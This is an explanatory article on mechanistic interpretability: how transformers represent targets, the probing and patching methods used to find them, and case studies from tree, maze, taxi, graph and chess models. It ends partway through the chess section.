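# How Transformers Represent Targets, and How to Find Them Across Layers and Reasoning Steps

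## What counts as a target inside a transformer, and the tools for finding one

A transformer is a type of neural network that takes in a sequence, usually text, and predicts what comes next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and researchers have trained smaller ones on chess games, mazes and arithmetic. Training adjusts a transformer's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its predictions are accurate. Because nobody writes the rules it follows, researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what it computes by examining and altering its internal states.

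A target is an internal state that represents the endpoint of an output early on and shapes the steps toward it. A transformer produces its output one step at a time, but the output often seems to be heading somewhere, as when the second line of a couplet arrives at a rhyme or a path through a maze arrives at the exit. A target may be guiding those steps, or each step may follow from the previous ones by learned habit. The output can look the same either way, so researchers have to examine the network's internals.

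### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer in turn reads the stream and adds to it.

A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, in language models only from earlier positions to later ones. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$, and leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as

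$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The whole run is one forward pass, and it yields one next token. To write a sentence, the model appends that token and runs again. A chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, takes many forward passes in a row.

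*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because layers add to it and it does no processing itself. What one layer writes stays there until another layer deletes it. The paper reports hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons delete information by writing the negative of what they read. Because information persists, a state that appears at one token can still matter twenty tokens later, when attention heads in higher layers retrieve it. The stream also has no preferred axes, so information about a target will usually lie along a direction that spans many coordinates. Most of the tools below therefore look for directions rather than single neurons.

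### A target is not a prompt, an action or a forecast

A prompt might tell a model to walk an agent to the green square of a grid. The activations over the word "green" will encode green simply because the word is in the prompt. The stated goal becomes a target representation only if the model carries it to the places where it chooses moves, in a form that stands for the outcome. It is more striking when the prompt never names the outcome and the model has to work it out, as when it chooses a rhyme word.

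In the online dialogue *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, by habryka and dxu, dxu suggests that a goal representation arises when the outcome is easier to describe than an equivalent set of constraints on the paths leading to it. Tic-tac-toe doesn't need one, since a player can be perfect with short-sighted rules. As paths grow longer and more numerous, rules about them get unwieldy and describing the endpoint becomes simpler by comparison. This is an argument about what training would favour, not evidence that any given model works that way.

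A target is different from the next action, though the two are easy to confuse. A forward pass ends in a choice of one token, so the late layers must represent that token, and finding this representation is not evidence that the model represents anything further ahead. If the green square lies to the north in most of the data, a classifier meant to detect "green square" may actually be detecting "about to go north". The experiment therefore needs cases where the same move serves different targets.

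A model may also represent whether its reasoning is likely to succeed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained classifiers to separate reasoning states that go with success from those that go with failure in two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. All 50 classifiers beat a control based only on how far along the reasoning was. But this success signal could be identical for a problem whose answer is 12 and one whose answer is 90, so it doesn't identify the answer the model is working toward.

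### Four tests

Claims about targets differ a lot in strength, and it helps to have a scale:

1. The target is decodable: a classifier can read it from the activations before the model gets there.
2. Changing that state changes the outcome.
3. The state also shapes the steps before the outcome, so that they fit it.
4. After a disturbance, the model returns to the same target.

Decodability is the easiest of these to show. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A classifier could probably predict its tokens far in advance, but nobody would say that the model plans.

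Their definition of latent planning (planning that the model doesn't write out) has two conditions, which correspond to the tests of changed outcome and changed steps. The first is forward planning. Given an input of $n$ tokens, the model must hold a representation of some token or concept $t$ that causes it to output $t$ at position $n+k$, where $k>1$ rules out the immediate next token. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation must also cause the model to output a context in which $t$ fits. For example, in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop "Austin" from appearing. That would be forward planning. It would count as backward planning only if the Austin representation also caused the word "is", and it almost certainly doesn't, since "is" is predictable without knowing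 the capital. By contrast, a model that writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" as a later word meets the backward condition.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) sets a lower bar. It calls a representation "planning-compatible" if a classifier can detect it, and a "causally active planning site" only if intervening on it changes the outcome, but it requires no further test. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether language models plan comes from people applying different tests.

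Returning after a disturbance is the hardest to establish, and it doesn't strictly include the others. A model might get back on course by rereading the prompt at each step, with no lasting internal target. The output can also recover because other attention heads, previously idle, take over when researchers disable certain heads. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, cite a measurement in which this backup compensated for about 0.7 of the lost effect. To establish a return, an experiment has to show that the disturbance pushed the model off course and that the model then came back to the original target, not merely to some sensible output.

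### Reading a state: probes and the logit lens

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations. In the linear case it is

$$\hat y = g(W h + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation, $\hat y$ the predicted property, $W$ and $b$ the learned numbers, and $g$ a function that turns scores into a prediction. The researcher collects activations from many runs, labels each with the fact of interest (which exit the agent later reached, say), fits the probe on some of them and scores it on the rest. A high score means that the information is there in an accessible form. It can't show that any later layer uses it. A low score isn't proof of absence either, since the information may sit in a form that this probe can't express.

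A probe may also have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed an older language model, ELMo, for parts of speech, then trained the same probes to predict random tags assigned to each word. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the random one, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The probes did almost equally well on the real task, but the gap between real and random scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the larger probe and 26 for the linear one. The larger probe could memorise words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss on the real task. Dropout, the usual remedy, didn't reliably help.

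This is the argument for shuffled labels and small probes, both of which are now standard. There is less agreement on how to shuffle. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that Hewitt and Liang's nonsense task is nothing like language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but keeps one tag throughout the control, so the best possible solution is a lookup table. The objection seems right, and the practical answer is to shuffle in a way that preserves the shortcut of concern. In the study of success and failure above, that shortcut was position in the reasoning, so the control shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. This kept each position's success rate the same and randomized everything else.

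The logit lens needs no training. It takes the stream at a middle layer and applies the model's own unembedding early:

$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell.$$

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that it fails to give plausible predictions in some models, and researchers have responded by fitting a small correction for each layer. The logit lens detects only what is already in the format of an output token, so it tends to show the next action and can miss a target in another format. The Jacobian lens, a newer related method, is used to look for words that a state makes more likely later on. Like a probe, the logit lens reads information from a state without showing that the model uses that information.

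### Changing a state: patching and steering

Activation patching goes after use directly. Heimersheim and Nanda's example starts from the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model should complete with "Rome". Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. Then run it on the Colosseum prompt, but at one chosen layer and position overwrite the activation with the saved one. See how far the logits move from "Rome" toward "Paris", and repeat for every layer and position of interest. With $m$ for the gap between the two logits, $f(x)$ for the normal run and $\tilde h$ for the saved activation, the effect is

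$$m\big(f(x)\big) - m\big(f(x \mid h \leftarrow \tilde h)\big).$$

The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching from the Louvre prompt isolates the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead locate the language of the prompt, since the landmark stays the same.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. Patching the wrong landmark into the good run tests whether a component is necessary, and patching the right landmark into the bad run tests whether it is sufficient. Either test can miss a component that matters. If two heads each suffice alone, breaking one changes nothing, and if the model needs both, restoring only one changes nothing. The logit gap can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model lowers the logit of a confident wrong answer, which looks like progress toward the right one. A full-width patch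 replaces everything in the vector that differs between the two runs, so a positive result shows that something there matters without identifying what.

Path patching narrows the intervention to one route. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain it on a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each adding to a stream. The input $x$ reaches the output by four routes, and the trick is to give each its own copy:

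$$G(x_0,x_1,x_2,x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

With all four copies equal, this is the original network. If we replace only $x_3$ with another input, any change in the output must have come through $f_0$ and then $f_1$. The method can show that an accepted explanation is incomplete. Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, had a simple and widely accepted explanation in terms of a few routes. In a two-layer model, those routes accounted for 28.2% of the effect, and adding the most obvious missing ones brought that to 48.6%. Even a complete list of routes would show only where the information travels, not what the network computes from it.

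Steering drops the second run and adds a direction to the stream:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \text{mean}(h \mid A) - \text{mean}(h \mid B).$$

Here $A$ and $B$ might be runs that end at two different exits, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If adding $v$ sends the agent to exit $A$, the direction has causal influence. But Barez and colleagues warn that one push can alter several features at once, or work through pathways that the model doesn't normally use. A large enough push can also change behaviour simply by disrupting the model's computation.

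The control for that is a random direction of equal length or, when steering single features, an equal number of random features. This control is easy to beat because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with any direction that matters. A vector for a different target makes a tougher comparison. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compared controls that used random labels with controls that used random directions, and found that they differed more in spread than in average. The same raw margin can therefore be impressive against one control and ordinary against the other, unless the researcher scales it by the control's spread.

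### A probe and a patch in two dimensions

A target can be readable from part of an activation that later layers don't use. Suppose a maze model's activation has two coordinates, and is $(2, 2)$ when the model is heading for the left exit and $(-2, -2)$ when it is heading for the right exit. Suppose also that later layers use only the second coordinate, $h_2$, and that the logit for "left" minus the logit for "right" is $2h_2$.

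Suppose we fit a probe that uses only the first coordinate, with $w = (1, 0)$, $b = 0$, and the probability of "left" equal to $1/(1+e^{-w\cdot h})$. That probability is 0.88 on runs to the left exit and 0.12 on runs to the right, so the probe classifies every run correctly.

To test it, patch along that one direction. Ferrando and colleagues give the formula for a unit direction $u$:

$$\tilde h = h - (h\cdot u)\,u + (h_{\text{source}}\cdot u)\,u.$$

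Suppose a run to the left exit has activation $h = (2,2)$, and the source is a run to the right exit. For $u = (1,0)$, the patched activation is $(-2, 2)$. The probe's probability for "left" falls from 0.88 to 0.12, so it now predicts "right", but the logit gap is still $2 \times 2 = 4$ and the agent still goes left. For $u = (0,1)$, the patched activation is $(2,-2)$. The logit gap becomes $-4$ and the agent goes right, while the probe's probability for "left" stays at 0.88.

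Patching the whole vector would also have sent the agent right, which could have been mistaken for support for the probe. Steering also shows which axis controls the agent's choice. A push of length 3 down the second axis gives $(2,-1)$ and a gap of $-2$, so the agent switches exits. An equal push down the first axis gives $(-1, 2)$ and leaves its choice unchanged.

### Decodable but not used: the base-digit transformer

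Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found much the same thing in a trained network. They taught small transformers of ten layers to extract digits. The prompt gives a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the model must output

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

With $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the answer is 15. Three separately trained networks averaged 99.83% on combinations of number and base that weren't in their training data. The task is useful because its formula gives the intermediate steps, which are to compute $B^D$, divide, round down, and take the remainder. If the network works that way, those quantities should appear inside it. They are intermediate results rather than targets, but both raise the same problem of telling whether the network uses a quantity it contains.

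Linear probes found all of them. At the position of the digit $D$, the probe for $B^D$ reached an $R^2$ of 1.00 (a perfect fit) at the first point in the stream, and the probe for the quotient $N/B^D$ reached 0.96 by layer 2. The final answer was readable late, at the output positions, with an $R^2$ of 0.94. Regressing the quotient on the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ gave only 0.50, so the probes weren't just exploiting an easy correlation. The model appeared to follow the textbook algorithm in roughly the right order.

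As a control, Darade and Thorat ran the same probes on untrained copies of the networks, with random weights. The probes could still read the intermediate quantities well, in some cases nearly as well as after training, so much of what they picked up came from the architecture and the way the data was laid out.

They then cut the attention from the output positions to the $D$ position, layer by layer. Accuracy stayed at 99.75% when they cut it in layers 4 to 9, but fell to 35.06% when they cut it in layers 1 to 9. So the output depended on attention to that position in the early layers, although the quotient is most readable at layer 2 and remains readable well beyond it.

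The decisive experiment patched only this route. For each prompt, it used a donor prompt that differed in only one of the three inputs, and replaced what the output positions received from the $D$ position with the donor's version. If the quotient travelled along this route, a donor with a different $N$ should change the answer, since the quotient depends on $N$. But the models gave the original answer 100% of the time. Donors with a different $B$ had no effect either. When the donor differed in $D$, the models switched to the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. So although a linear probe could read the quotient at the $D$ position, the output positions used only the information there about which digit the prompt had asked for.

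A wider search for important routes found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output mostly by separate routes. Keeping only about a fifth of the candidate connections preserved 93.40% accuracy. Of the 18 routes found in at least one of the three networks, 17 appeared in all three.

This is a tiny model with one narrow task, and the negative result covers only the routes Darade and Thorat tested. They didn't analyze the computation at the output positions after the three inputs arrive, and the network may still do its division there.

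## Small transformers that find paths through trees and mazes

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a small transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a chosen leaf. Its mechanism is still the clearest known example of how a transformer works toward a goal. Researchers can read the network's intermediate steps and tie them to its output. The base-digit transformer also contained readable quantities, but its output positions didn't use them along the routes tested.

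Each tree has 16 numbered nodes, each with at most two children. The prompt lists the 15 edges as pairs of parent and child, followed by the goal and the root. The model then writes the path from root to goal, one node per forward pass. At a fork, the model usually can't tell from the edges around the current node which branch leads to the goal, so it has to trace the connection within a single pass. The model has six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. It can't have memorised the answers, since there are about $2\times10^{20}$ such trees.

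### Climbing one level per layer

The first layer's head copies the parent in each edge into the child's position, so that one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal from its place in the prompt to the final position, where the model will choose the next node. This copy of the goal is a target representation.

From layer 2 on, the heads repeat one operation. They look for the edge whose child is the node most recently written at the final position, and copy that edge's parent there. Brinkmann and colleagues call them deduction heads, by analogy with induction heads, but they work in reverse, from the second member of a pair back to the first:

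$$[A][B]\ \ldots\ [B] \rightarrow [A].$$

One example is a tree half the usual size, with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→8, 3→4, 3→5, 5→6 and 6→7. The root is 1 and the goal is 7.

| Layer | What the head copies to the final position | Path held there afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, the goal | 7 |
| 2 | 6, from the edge 6→7 | 6→7 |
| 3 | 5, from the edge 5→6 | 5→6→7 |
| 4 | 3, from the edge 3→5 | 3→5→6→7 |
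| 5 | 1, from the edge 1→3 | 1→3→5→6→7 |
| 6 | no further node, since the climb has reached the root | 1→3→5→6→7 |

The next node is 3, which comes directly after 1 on the stored path. The path doesn't include the dead ends 2, 8 and 4, because every node has only one parent and so there is only one way to climb from the goal. Once the model has written 3, that token becomes the final position. The model copies the goal there too and climbs again.

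Probe results support the copying steps. Brinkmann and colleagues scored the probes with F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. At the child's position, the F1 of a probe for the whole edge rose from 0.11 before the first layer to 1.00 after it. At the parent's position it reached only 0.19, which makes sense because the child is the later token and attention can't bring information back from it. The F1 of the goal probe, which reads the positions where the model writes its path, rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

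For the climb they used causal scrubbing, a relative of activation patching. The researcher first states what a component represents, then replaces its output with the output from another input on which that one thing is the same. If the statement is right, the swap should do no harm. Here the statement was that the head in layer $\ell$ writes the node $\ell-1$ edges above the goal, so the donor tree shared that node with the original and could differ elsewhere. The score is

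$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{random}}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of prediction error, and "random" stands for a model that gives every token the same probability. For paths of up to five edges, the scores were close to 1, meaning that the swaps cost almost nothing.

A head that did nothing would also pass this test, since swapping its output would be harmless. But the heads can't all do nothing, because each layer has only one head and information about the path can't reach the final position any other way.

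### Paths longer than the stack of layers

The network uses its first layer to gather edges, so with $L$ layers it can climb at most $L-1$ edges, or five in this case. Some of the trees have longer paths, and the model still solves nearly all of them.

It does so partly by climbing from several nodes at once. The model uses commas and other positions that hold nothing it still needs as working memory. Brinkmann and colleagues call these positions register tokens. Each one starts at some node and climbs from there. Suppose the full path is A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H. After layer 4, the final position holds E→F→G→H, and a register token that started at E would hold B→C→D→E. The last layers can join the two fragments at E, which gives B as the next node.

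The register tokens come before the goal in the prompt, so the nodes they start from can't depend on it. Each token tends to start from the same node across trees; position 36, for example, usually starts from node 6. The model therefore prepares fragments of routes before it has a target, and later uses the ones that fit. A probe that finds part of a route inside a network may be detecting a fragment prepared before the network had a target.

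After layer 4, a probe could read the fragments from the register positions with an F1 of 0.93. Patching those positions with activations from another tree had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away and very little at five. It had a significant effect at longer distances, so the model needs the fragments only when the simple climb doesn't cover the whole path.

The model also has a fallback that ignores the goal. In the last two layers, every edge that doesn't start at the current node lowers the logit of its child and raises the logit of its parent. For most nodes in the middle of the tree, these changes roughly cancel. The current node's children don't get the reduction, because their incoming edges start at the current node, so those with children of their own end up with higher logits. Moving to one of them is a good guess when the goal is far away, because a leaf would be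 a dead end. The F1 score of probes for the current node's children rose from 0 after layer 4 to 0.98 after layer 6. Because of this fallback, a correct move at a fork doesn't prove that the model traced the path back from the goal.

The model was trained on edges in shuffled order, but Brinkmann and colleagues analyzed it only on prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. A preliminary look at other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different register tokens.

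### Maze-solvers and their maps

A maze is also a graph, with cells as nodes and openings as edges. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on text that lists the connected cells, the start, the target and the path. They then tried to decode the whole maze from a single position, the token that introduces the path. In their best model, linear probes identified more than 90% of the walls, though the outer walls, which are present in every maze, account for some of that accuracy. The probes worked best at layer 2 of 12, so the model builds its map of the maze early.

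The same model reached the target in 99.2% of test mazes, but only 84.0% of its paths respected the walls. The gap was larger for a smaller model trained on mazes without forks and tested on mazes with them, which reached the target 94.5% of the time with only 37.5% of its paths valid. These rates may overstate how strongly the models head for the target, because many of the bad outputs were an invalid path followed by the target cell and the closing marker. A model could learn that ending by rote, since every training path has it. One attention head consistently attended to the marker just after the target's coordinates, which may be part of how the model retrieves the target, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues didn't test this by intervention. Their evidence that the model uses the map was also indirect, since it was only that the map became readable at about the same points in training at which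 performance jumped.

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) went on to edit the map inside the model. Their two six-layer models, nicknamed Stan and Terry, have about 19 million parameters each and solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. In both, attention heads in the first layer gather information about the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows them, much as the tree model does for an edge. To isolate individual connections, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Terry represented each connection with one feature, while Stan used two, one specific to that connection and one shared across semicolons. This may explain why earlier attempts to edit such models along a single probe direction had failed.

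Turning on the feature for a missing connection could make the model route its path through the imaginary opening. Turning off a feature to block a real opening generally worked less well. With Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals never did. The removal failures are weak evidence about the map, because the test required prompts with more connections than Stan saw in training, which it can't handle.

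So these models do use their maps. The edits leave the target alone, however, and show nothing about how the model represents it.

### A compass that points to the destination

A larger navigation model gives better evidence about the target. Earlier researchers trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of moves such as N or SW. They concluded from the generated routes that the internal map was incoherent. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the 48-layer version trained on random walks and found a faithful map. They also found a plane in the residual stream, which they call a goal compass, where the angle gives the direction from the current intersection to the destination.

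To find it, they sorted rides into 16 bins by the bearing of the destination. They centred the activations to reduce the influence of the current intersection, then averaged them within each bin. With $m_k$ for the average in bin $k$ and $\beta_k$ for the bearing at its centre, the plane is spanned by

$$p = \sum_k m_k \cos\beta_k \quad\text{and}\quad q = \sum_k m_k \sin\beta_k.$$

A new activation's position along these axes gives an angle. At layer 16, this angle differed from the true bearing by a median of 18.1°.

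The model also uses this plane. When Beckmann and colleagues set the compass to a chosen bearing at every move, the taxi followed it over 12 moves, again with a median error of 18.1°. When they removed the plane, at least 99.5% of moves stayed legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane left that share at 94%.

This compass reading carries less information about the target than the goal node in the tree model, because two destinations in the same direction produce the same reading. A separate feature marks arrival, and adding it when the taxi was far from its destination made "stop" the top choice in 98.3% of cases. Another activation direction controls how directly the taxi travels. The model learned from random walks and tends to meander, but steering along this direction cut the average completed route from 3.72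 to 1.26 times the shortest possible length.

The detour test of the taxi model is a rare test of recovery after a disturbance. The researchers replaced three quarters of the model's moves with the legal move it rated least likely, and stopped when it had just enough moves left to reach the destination. The model, which was trained on random walks, succeeded on 63.1% of rides, while a network of the same size trained on noisy shortest paths succeeded on 0.2%. That network also had a working representation of the goal's direction, with a steering error of 23.2°, but its position was reliably readable at only 17.1% of intersections, against 99.6% for the taxi model. Representing the goal's direction doesn't seem to be enough without a reliable representation of position. Even the successful recoveries may come from rereading the destination in the prompt at each move.

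### Learning to search larger graphs

In a general graph, a node can have several parents, so a search back from the goal also runs into forks. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to give the next node on the way to a goal in directed graphs without cycles. Random graphs rarely require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them failed on deeper problems. A model was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 nodes when it was trained on a balanced set, in which every search depth was equally common and shortcuts didn't help.

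Saparov and colleagues found a mechanism that is more parallel than climbing one edge per layer. The position for each node stores the set of nodes reachable from it. At each layer, the model merges this set with the one stored at one of the farthest nodes in the set, so the reach can double. Four such layers could cover 16 steps, while climbing would cover four. To check this, the researchers altered attention weights one at a time on 2,000 inputs and looked for an unbroken series of merges along the path from start to goal. They found one for almost all inputs in the trained models but not in an untrained model. The merges weren't always as large as they could have been, which helps explain why a model trained on depths up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

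As the maximum graph size grew, the fraction of training runs in which the model learned the task shrank toward zero. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, bigger models did not find the solution more reliably. Training the model to write out its search made the task easier, but the model still had difficulty with larger graphs.

Transformers can represent graph search, so the obstacle lies elsewhere. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that two layers are enough to write out a depth-first search, in which the model follows one branch until it fails, backs up and tries another. With $k \geq 3$ layers, the model can also look $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead before choosing a branch, or 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. The paper also proves that training on suitable examples leads to the two-layer solution.

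Unsuitable training examples can keep a transformer from learning the correct algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer that decides whether two nodes are connected. With $L$ layers, it can handle graphs in which connected nodes are up to $3^L$ steps apart. The model learns the correct algorithm if most training graphs stay within this limit, but if most exceed it, the model learns a rule of thumb based on how many neighbours each node has. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) finds good results on low-dimensional grids and poor ones on graphs made of many separate chains. On high-dimensional grids, having more nodes improved the results.

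Next-token training adds another difficulty. Suppose several chains lead away from one start node, and the model must write out the chain that ends at the target. During training, it is given the correct previous node at every step, so it can predict each node after the first by looking up a single edge. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that only one token per example, the first node of the chain, is then left to teach the model to work back from the target.

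### Convolutional and recurrent networks

Some of the most direct edits to a target come from networks that aren't transformers. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The network is convolutional, meaning that it processes an image of the maze with local filters. They identified 11 channels, or grids of activations, that track where the cheese is. Writing a positive value into one channel near a chosen square drew the agent to that square. In 13×13 mazes, the normalised probability of the path to the chosen square averaged 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must also track it in other ways. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) studied a network that plays a box-pushing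 puzzle in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers used a probe to read the direction in which boxes would later move from each square. Editing the activations to change the probe's reading also changed where the boxes went, so the network uses this plan. It sometimes revises the plan, but the researchers found no mechanism that compares alternative plans.

A recurrent network runs the same layers repeatedly and carries its state between rounds, so it can keep extending a plan before it acts. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) cites a 4.7% improvement in the Sokoban network's solve rate when it receives the first observation ten times, which gives it extra rounds of computation. A fixed stack of layers can't do this within one forward pass, so the tree model has to answer after layer 6 even if its climb is unfinished.

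Looped transformers apply the same idea by running one block several times. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) illustrates the benefit of looping with a connectivity task. The input is a matrix $P_G$ that mixes each node with its direct neighbours. The power $P_G^m$ spreads information up to $m$ edges, and as $m$ grows it approaches a matrix that shows which nodes are connected. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), training with more loops let a model learn longer chains of inference without extra parameters, though seven and eight loops both reached a maximum of 16 steps. An ordinary transformer can get a similar benefit by writing down its steps, since each written token starts a new pass.

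### From toy models to large ones

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found that large language models planned far fewer steps ahead than the dozens their layers would allow if they climbed one edge per layer. The models were given star-shaped graphs with branches of equal length and had to name the first node on the way to the target, with no written reasoning. A small eight-layer transformer learned to plan three steps ahead. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026 that they could test only by prompting, reached seven.

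These figures seem to reflect how hard it is to discover the method when training rewards only the final answer. Layer count doesn't explain them, since eight layers would allow a climb of seven edges and adding more layers didn't get the small transformer past three. Language models trained on five-step problems could go on to solve eight-step ones, but models trained directly on eight-step problems guessed at random. When Xu and colleagues instead taught models to write out the backward trace, the models solved 20-step graphs after 20 training updates.

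Some evidence suggests that large models also work backward. When fine-tuned language models failed on deeper graphs, they often gave a node that was on the correct branch but too far along it. Such errors made up 95% of Qwen 2.5-7B's failures. A model that climbed from the target and stopped too early would make the same mistake. But this evidence comes from the models' outputs, not from interventions inside them. These errors also made up a smaller share of more capable models' failures, perhaps because those models combine several strategies.

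Other models are more likely to share parts of the tree model's mechanism than the whole algorithm. Stan and Terry also gather each connection at one position, and the tree model's copying heads resemble heads found in pretrained language models. The full algorithm seems to depend more on the setup. Brinkmann and colleagues gave parents and children different tokens, and each node in their trees has only one path up to the root. Models trained on other graphs merged reachable sets instead, and Stan and Terry stored the same kind of maze in different ways. Researchers can test whether a large model also works backward from its goal. If it does, the intermediate nodes should appear layer by layer, starting with those nearest the goal, and replacing one of them should change the answer.

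## A chess transformer that represents future moves

Unlike a maze prompt, which specifies the exit, a chess position doesn't show where an attack will end, so a network that represents the mating square two turns ahead must have computed that target. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such representations in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine.

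Leela normally combines a neural network with tree search, a procedure that plays out possible continuations and compares them. Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network without search. It reads a position and gives every legal move a probability in one forward pass. A Lichess bot that used a slightly smaller Leela network without search reached a rating above 2600, below the best humans but far above most amateurs. Leela's developers had trained the policy network on the results of searches by an earlier version. The network could imitate those results by looking ahead itself, or by having learned which moves a search tends to favour in which positions.

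### One pass and sixty-four squares

The policy network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own residual stream. Attention runs between squares in both directions. To score a move from square $s$ to square $t$, the network combines the final vectors at those two squares:

$$\text{logit}(s \to t) = a(h_s)\cdot b(h_t),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are small MLPs. No other square enters the score directly, so anything the network works out elsewhere on the board has to reach one of these two squares before the end. Jenner and colleagues guessed that earlier layers follow a similar convention and keep information about a future move on the squares which that move involves. This gave them specific places to look.

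### Choosing the puzzles

Many good chess moves need no look-ahead, so Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles likely to require it instead of sampling positions at random. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and an annotated best line for both sides. To remove the easy ones, they discarded any puzzle in which a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in that line. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, because a failed puzzle could involve any of many wrong lines, leaving no single continuation to look for inside the network. Finally, they required the weak network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, because the player's next move can't be predicted if the reply is uncertain.

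Filtering left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. Sacrifices are heavily overrepresented among them. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects below were generally weaker in the other 17% of selected puzzles. Jenner adds, in an online post with the same title as the paper, that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions. The results therefore cover difficult, forcing positions that Leela gets right, and they don't establish how much of its ordinary play depends on look-ahead.

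### A knight sacrifice on g6

In one of the puzzles, Black's king is on h8. White moves a knight to g6, giving check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 with checkmate, which is the third move if each side's turn counts as one. The knight sacrifice makes sense only because it leads to mate, so if Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of g6.

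For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues generated many small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and selected one that made Leela rate the winning move much lower but barely changed the weak network's rating of it. Such a change should mostly leave shallow heuristics unaffected. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

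In the g6 puzzle, the altered square was h6. In the early layers, patching h6 did the most damage, because the two inputs differ only on that square. In the late layers, patching g6 did the most, because the network reads the knight move's score from there. In the middle layers, the most damage came from patching h4, where the rook would land two turns later.

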